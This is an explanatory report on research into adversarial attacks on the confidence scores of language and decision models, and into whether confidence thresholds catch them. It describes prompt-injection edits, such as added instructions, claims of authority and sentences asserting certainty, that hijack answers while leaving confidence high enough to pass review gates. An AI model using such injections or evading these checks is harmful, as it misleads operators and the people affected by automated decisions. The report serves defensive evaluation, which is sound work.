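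An attack that substitutes synonyms lowered the stated confidence on 29.3% of the questions. Confidence fell by an average of 18.5 points on those questions and 5.8 points over all questions. The attack also changed 22.2% of the originally correct answers. An attack that randomly substitutes, swaps and deletes words lowered confidence by 7.6 points over all questions and changed 42.0% of the originally correct answers. With the larger models Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, average confidence fell by 4.2 to 6.6 points.

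Unlike the image experiments, these do not isolate confidence. The search stopped when the answer changed, so the final confidence sometimes belonged to a different answer. The largest shifts in confidence also occurred where the answer changed. However, Obadinma and Zhu tested variants that focus on confidence and found that vulnerability did not depend strongly on whether the answer changed.

They also searched for short strings of words that would lower confidence on many questions when added to the model's system prompt. The largest average drop was 29.5 points, for Llama-3-8B on one task with one way of asking for confidence. Averaged over all tasks and ways of asking, confidence fell 10.3 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.6 for GPT-3.5. The strings changed 55.9% of Llama's correct answers, but randomly chosen words about uncertainty changed 45.2%. Most of the changes therefore reflect how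 easily the model switches answers, rather than how effective the strings are.

Stated confidence often barely changes when the text does. When the experimenters deleted the most influential words one by one, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even after most of the question was gone. Altering film reviews to cause errors, without targeting confidence, changed it by at most 5 points. This makes confidence harder to lower but also a poor warning sign, because the model remains confident when it has little information.

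The study did not try to raise confidence because there was little room to do so: GPT-3.5's average stated confidence was already above 90% in most of the tests. If errors have similar scores, many would pass a confidence threshold of 0.90 without any attack.

Most of the defences failed because they themselves changed the stated confidence. Rewording the prompt changed it on 34% to 92% of questions with no attack present, depending on the task and the way of asking. Randomly changing characters in copies of the prompt changed it on 72% to 100%. Neither method reliably restored the original confidence when an attack was present. Filters that look for unnatural or suspicious text let most of the attacked prompts through, because the attack in this test used a language model to rephrase its added text to sound natural.

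### Certified bounds

Certification aims to prove a limit that holds under every permitted change. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) derive such worst-case limits for calibration. They give an exact formula for a bound on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and true outcomes. Their bound on the ECE is only approximate, as the ECE is harder to bound because an attack can move answers from one confidence bin to another.

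*CalCErt* (2026) bounds the miscalibration in each bin for medical images. It estimates how fast confidence can change near an image, a rate known as the local Lipschitz constant $L$. If an attacker can move the image by a distance of at most $r$, then

$$|\mathrm{conf}(x') - \mathrm{conf}(x)| \le L\,r.$$

Suppose a group of answers has a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.88, and no permitted change can alter the labels or move the confidence by more than 0.05. The gap between confidence and accuracy can then grow from 0.02 to at most 0.07, plus a margin for the limited size of the test set. *CalCErt* reports usable bounds across 11 classification tasks. But the method estimates $L$, and an attacker can exceed the bound if the estimate is too low.

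For a gate, a limit on how far an attack can move each answer's confidence is more useful than a bound on average miscalibration, which doesn't identify the answers an attacker has moved. If no attack can move the confidence by more than 0.05, an operator who wants an unaltered confidence of at least 0.90 can set the threshold at 0.95. The drawback is that all ordinary answers with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 now go to a person.

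Calculating such limits can also require a lot of computing power. Obadinma and colleagues tried a method that adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the confidence over them. A small change to the image can shift this average only by a limited amount, which gives a provable lower limit. The method needed 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 was between 59% and 76%, depending on whether and how the images had been attacked. The ordinary network's accuracy was 88.1%.

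For a short text, the exhaustive test for label changes runs the classifier on every permitted version, so it also gives the exact range of the classifier's confidence across those versions. That range is guaranteed only for changes the attack's rules allow, not for others such as an extra substitution or an added sentence.

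## Tests of services that act on confidence

For a decision model, an added sentence is a more realistic threat than a swapped synonym. The operator of a service writes the question and the permitted answers, but the text the model judges often comes from someone else, such as a customer with a complaint or the author of an article. That person can add a misleading argument or an instruction to the text, which is called prompt injection. The model can still return only the permitted answers, but the added text can influence which one it returns and its confidence.

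Two groups published preprints on this threat in autumn 2026. Hu and colleagues counted how often an attacked service takes a wrong action without review. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, measured how many attacks a confidence threshold stops.

### The JevAdvBench questions

JevAdvBench contains 862 questions from 71 scenarios, in areas such as customer support, content moderation and financial commands. Jev answers each question with yes or no, a choice among options, or a rating. For each question, an automated search tried up to 12 kinds of edit to find a version of the request that Jev would answer wrongly.

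Language models checked whether the correct answer to each of the 7,802 altered requests had stayed the same, and removed 28% of the requests. The share of correct decisions that the attacks flipped then fell from 55.1% to 46.3%.

The review is not very reliable. When another language model judged about 50 of the altered requests, it agreed with the stricter stage of the review on 74% of them. Cohen's kappa was only 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Hu and colleagues had also used these judgments to tune the stricter stage, so agreement on new requests could be lower. They report a more conservative success rate of 32.3%, which counts every removed edit as a failed attack. Both rates would still be too high if some edits that changed the correct answer passed the review.

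Random variation explains almost none of the flips. Jev can give different answers to the same request, but only 0.17% of the decisions changed when the researchers repeated unaltered requests.

### Rewording and added arguments

The table shows, in percent, how Jev responded to eight kinds of edit. The first column of figures covers all questions. The other three cover only choices and ratings that Jev had answered correctly with a confidence of at least 0.8 before the attack. The last column is the product of the two before it.

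| Edit | Correct decisions flipped | Answers still at 0.8 or above | Wrong among those | Wrong automatic actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 8.0 | 85.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Synonyms | 9.1 | 78.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Changed characters | 24.1 | 72.7 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| Added opinion | 57.5 | 37.2 | 41.0 | 15.3 |
| Added irrelevant text | 67.4 | 41.5 | 56.3 | 23.4 |
| Added flawed argument | 77.2 | 33.3 | 81.6 | 27.2 |
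| Added claim of authority | 86.1 | 32.1 | 95.7 | 30.7 |
| Added instructions | 92.0 | 42.1 | 98.1 | 41.3 |
| All 12 kinds | 46.3 | 58.7 | 23.5 | 13.8 |

Synonyms and paraphrases, the edits closest to those of TextFooler, rarely changed a decision. When they did, Jev's confidence nearly always fell below the gate. Added text was much more effective, even when it contained no instructions. Only 17 of the 536 flawed arguments contained wording typical of a command, and the others flipped 77.6% of decisions. The figure for irrelevant text is less certain, because the review removed 57% of those edits for changing the correct answer.

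A gate at 0.8 therefore works best against the edits that do the least damage. Answers that passed the gate were wrong more often than attacked answers in general when the attack used instructions or claims of authority. High confidence clearly did not indicate a correct answer in these cases, although the comparison is rough because the two columns cover different sets of questions.

### The cost of an attacked gate

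Across all 12 kinds of edit, 58.7% of the attacked answers still passed the gate, and 23.5% of those were wrong. A service with this gate would have taken a wrong automatic action on 13.8% of the attacked requests. Before the attack, it would have handled all of them correctly without a reviewer.

The reject rule gives a threshold of 0.8 when an error costs five times as much as a review. If a review costs 1, the 13.8 wrong actions per 100 attacked requests cost 69 and the 41.3 reviews cost about 41, for a total of 110. Reviewing every request would cost less, at 100.

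Hu and colleagues also tried a confidence threshold of 0.99. The service then automated only 37.7% of the attacked requests, but 7.9% of the answers it executed were still wrong, or about 3 wrong actions per 100 attacked requests. At the same costs, the total falls to about 77, although a stricter threshold also sends more ordinary requests to reviewers. But operators usually choose a threshold this high because errors are very expensive. If an error costs 100 times as much as a review, 3 errors cost three times as much as reviewing all 100 requests.

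Yes-or-no questions need a different gate because Jev returns only the probability of "yes" for them. For choices and ratings, it returns a separate confidence score, whose formula its developer has not published. An operator could send yes-or-no answers with probabilities near 0.5 to a person for review, but reviewing only those between 0.4 and 0.6 would have missed 51.9% of the flipped yes-or-no answers in the first version of JevAdvBench.

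That first version had 812 questions and used fixed texts instead of a search, so it shows what an attacker can do with little effort. Adding an outside observer's opinion to the text flipped 12.1% of decisions and pushed 38.0% of the confident choices and ratings below 0.8, compared with 0.5% when the researchers resent the unaltered request. The decision stayed the same in 119 of the 154 cases that fell below 0.8, so most of the extra reviews would have been unnecessary.

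In the same experiment, low confidence was partly a property of the request, even without an attack. Confidence after the attack distinguished flipped decisions from unflipped ones with an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.808 for confidence before the attack. For the added opinion, the two figures were almost equal, at 0.762 after and 0.751 before. Low confidence can thus identify text that is easy to attack, but these results don't show whether the model is also badly calibrated on such text.

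### Open models under the same attacks

Hu and colleagues also sent the altered requests to eight open decision models. Some returned lower confidence under attack instead of confident errors, which shifts the harm from wrong actions to extra work for reviewers. Others, such as decider-2b from the matched pair, did no better than Jev.

The comparison favors the open models, because the search had looked for edits that work against Jev.

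### Ranking attacks and stopping them

Yao and colleagues tested five systems on AG News. Gpt-6-luna, a commercial service from OpenAI, and open-bosun, which anyone can download and run, are decision models. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash are general language models that answer with the letter of an option, so the probabilities of the letters serve as label probabilities. The fifth, an older type of classifier, scores how well each label follows from the text.

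For each of 200 articles, the researchers picked a wrong topic at random and added text that named it as the correct one. They used five kinds of text in three positions. They call an answer hijacked if it changes to the attacker's topic, which happened in 15% to 54% of cases, depending on the system.

Low confidence distinguished the hijacked answers from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 on four of the five systems, but only 0.55 on open-bosun. A high AUROC does not guarantee that a usable threshold will stop the attacks, even when it looks good enough for a detector.

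Suppose a classifier gives 90 clean articles a confidence of 0.99 and ten other clean articles confidences between 0.55 and 0.70. Every hijacked answer has a confidence of 0.80. Each hijacked answer is less confident than 90 of the 100 clean ones, so the AUROC is 0.90. If the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of clean articles, the gate can flag only the five least confident clean articles. Its threshold lies between 0.55 and 0.70, so every hijacked answer passes.

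The operator in this example could catch every attack by raising the threshold to just above 0.80. The gate would then flag all ten uncertain clean articles, and if attacks are rare, most of its alarms would be false. The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use.

Yao and colleagues measured how many attacks a gate stops. They set the threshold for each system on 100 clean articles, allowing false alarms on at most 5% of them, and tested it on 200 others. For the three systems accessed through a provider's API (gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash), the threshold was between 0.62 and 0.70. The table shows the results for two injected texts. The plain text states the attacker's topic, and the other also asserts that this topic is certain.

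| System | Injected text | Answers hijacked | Median confidence of hijacked answers | Hijacked answers that the gate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | Plain | 60% | 0.68 | 67% |
| gpt-6-luna | With certainty | 99% | 0.96 | 99% |
| Kimi-K3 | Plain | 27% | 0.73 | 51% |
| Kimi-K3 | With certainty | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Plain | 21% | 0.79 | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | With certainty | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

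The gate flagged 4% of the clean test articles on each system, so the threshold worked as intended on ordinary text. But it missed 51% to 70% of the plain attacks, and 87% to 97% on the other two systems.

The figures for the plain attacks are imprecise. The 95% intervals for the three API-served systems together span 21% to 100%. One reason is that the threshold depends on the fifth least confident of the 100 calibration articles, and a different set could easily have moved it. There were also few hijacked answers, only about 50 on Kimi-K3 and 40 on Qwen3.8-Flash. Across the paper's four experiments with the plain text, which differ in their articles, text positions and ways of setting the threshold, the gate missed between 42% and 76% of hijacked answers.

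Yao and colleagues also chose this measure after planning the study. They had originally planned to count hijacked answers that pass the gate as a share of all attacked articles. By the original measure, 14% of the plain attacks succeeded unnoticed on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, and 40% on gpt-6-luna.

### Text that asserts certainty

The results are much clearer for the text that asserts certainty. Nearly every attacked article was hijacked, and the gate missed 99% to 100% of the hijacked answers. The researchers wrote the added sentence by hand without querying any of the systems, so an attacker could write a similar one without a search.

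The extra sentence could have raised the share of missed attacks only because it hijacked different articles. To check this, Yao and colleagues compared the two texts only on articles that both had hijacked. On gpt-6-luna and Kimi-K3, the gate still missed clearly more attacks when the text included the extra sentence. On Qwen3.8-Flash, there were too few shared articles to be sure.

These attacks still tended to have lower confidence than clean answers, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.79. Most clean answers had a confidence so close to 1 that even hijacked answers at 0.96 or 0.99 were slightly less confident. That difference is too small for any threshold to catch the attacks without many false alarms. In a separate experiment, the researchers searched for the most convincing text for each system. Even a gate that flagged 10% of clean articles missed almost all of the resulting attacks on the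 API-served systems.

A further test suggests why the gate fails. The researchers varied how certain the injected text claimed to be and looked at articles that every version had hijacked. The systems returned a higher probability for the attacker's topic when the text claimed more certainty, so the confidence score partly reflected a number that the attacker had supplied. The test covers only 16 articles on Kimi-K3, 39 on Qwen3.8-Flash and 83 on gpt-6-luna.

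None of the prompts included a warning to ignore instructions in the articles. Such a warning might reduce the number of hijacked answers, but Yao and colleagues did not test one.

### Where the ranking fails too

On open-bosun, low confidence was already a poor signal of hijacking, and the text from the search reversed the relationship. The hijacked answers had a median confidence of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for clean answers to the same articles, and the AUROC fell to 0.20. A gate that flagged low confidence would have flagged the clean answers first. An operator who knew this could flag high confidence instead, but an attacker could then return to a less insistent text.

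Yao and colleagues cite similar findings by Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram on open models that guard AI agents. Those models were no less confident in their reversed decisions than in their original ones. Sending reviewers the 5% of ordinary traffic on which the models were least confident lowered the share of attacks that got through only from 60.1% to 56.7%.

The ranking also depends on how hard the task is. Yao and colleagues repeated the first experiment with encyclopedia entries from DBpedia, which the systems classified almost perfectly, and with questions from Yahoo Answers in four categories that are easy to confuse. Accuracy on the clean Yahoo questions was 71% to 78%. The table gives the AUROC of low confidence.

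| System | AG News | DBpedia (easy) | Yahoo Answers (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Older classifier | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| open-bosun | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

On the Yahoo questions, low confidence was clearly better than guessing at detecting attacks only on gpt-6-luna and Kimi-K3. A likely reason is that the systems were already unsure about many clean questions, so lower confidence under attack stood out less. The injected texts also differed between tasks, so the difficulty of the questions may not explain the whole change. The gate was tested only on AG News, where the ranking was good, and there is no reason to expect it to do better on a task where the ranking is close to chance.

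### Asking a second model

An operator could compare the answers of two models instead of using confidence, but this fails if the same text misleads both. When the text that asserts certainty led one of the three API-served systems to give the attacker's topic, each of the other two also gave that topic for 99% to 100% of the same articles.

Asking the same system again in different words did not help either, because the second answer was also the attacker's topic on every hijacked article. Yao and colleagues combined this check with the confidence gate and still missed 99% to 100% of the attacks on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. On gpt-6-luna, the two wordings produced different answers on 7% of clean calibration articles, so the check alone exceeded the 5% limit on false alarms.

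A second model may be more useful against text that an attacker has tailored to one system. In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) searched for attacks on seven systems separately. All seven systems were right before the attack in 641 combinations of a text and a wrong answer. The search forced the wrong answer on all seven in only 72 of these, using a different text for each system. A single text that had to fool all seven at once would probably succeed less often. But the search fooled at least one system in every combination, so it matters which models the operator compares.

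### A gate at 0.85 on seven systems

Nobody appears to have repeated either preprint's experiments on the same questions. *JevBreak*, by Birur and colleagues, is the closest independent test because it covers Jev and gpt-6-luna and measures a confidence gate. It used 240 texts from 16 tasks, including complaints, contract clauses and software code. Each attack could only add text at the end and had to produce a specific wrong answer. Targeting each wrong answer in turn gave 990 attacks per system.

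The table shows the results in percent. The last column covers answers that had a confidence of at least 0.85 before the attack.

| System | Accuracy before attack | Correct answers changed to the target | Confident answers changed and still at 0.85 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2 | 31.6 | below 5 |
| Jev 1.13 | 98.3 | 36.6 | below 5 |
| strands-2B | 90.4 | 57.3 | below 5 |
| clef | 95.4 | 69.1 | below 5 |
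| decider-4b | 90.8 | 78.9 | about 20 |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0 | 88.2 | about 20 |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0 | 99.4 | nearly 90 |

The gate stopped most successful attacks on four of the systems. The clearest example is clef, which gave the attacker's answer in 69.1% of the attacks but rarely with high confidence. The open models differ from one another as much as the commercial ones do. Although strands-2B and decider-4b are about equally accurate on clean text, the gate was effective on strands-2B but let successful attacks through on decider-4b. GLiNER2.5, a small classifier, typically returned the attacker's answer with a confidence of 0.99.

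These results look much better for Jev 1.13 than the 13.8% of wrong automatic actions in JevAdvBench, but the tests differ. The questions and permitted edits are not the same, and the threshold here is slightly higher. The attacker also needed a particular wrong answer here, while in JevAdvBench any wrong answer usually counted as a success. Birur and colleagues ended their search once the system returned the target answer, as TextFooler does, without trying to raise its confidence. Hu and colleagues required a small margin beyond the point where the answer became wrong. The low figures in *JevBreak* therefore do not show that Jev's gate would stop an attacker who aims for high confidence.

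Birur and colleagues also found that confidence before the attack predicts robustness on Jev but not on gpt-6-luna. They sorted Jev's correct answers by the margin between the two most probable options. The attack's success rate fell from 62% in the quarter with the smallest margins to 21% in the quarter with the largest. On gpt-6-luna, it was between 84% and 92% in every quarter.

Attacks that fail to change an answer can still cause harm by lowering its confidence. Of the answers that were confident before a failed attack, between 66% and 91%, depending on the system, dropped below 0.85. Raising the threshold stops more wrong answers but also makes it easier for an attacker to fill the review queue.

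### Errors without an attacker

A gate can fail in the same way when nobody is attacking it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports that a gate calibrated on clean text no longer meets its target error rate on noisy text, and that a single typo can change a decision even when the model gave it a probability of 0.9999. Adding noise to the training data made the models more accurate on noisy text without reducing their accuracy on clean text.

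Option names can also cause confident errors. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) tested options whose names contradicted their definitions, as might happen after a careless change to a form. On one open decision model, confidence normally distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81. With contradictory names, accuracy fell to 13.6% and the AUROC to 0.24, so a gate would execute mainly wrong answers and send the right ones to a person.

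The paper proposes presenting the same decision in a second form and flagging any disagreement. This resembles the second question that failed against injected text, but it may work better here because presenting the options differently can remove a contradictory name, whereas an attacker's text remains in the article when the model rereads it.
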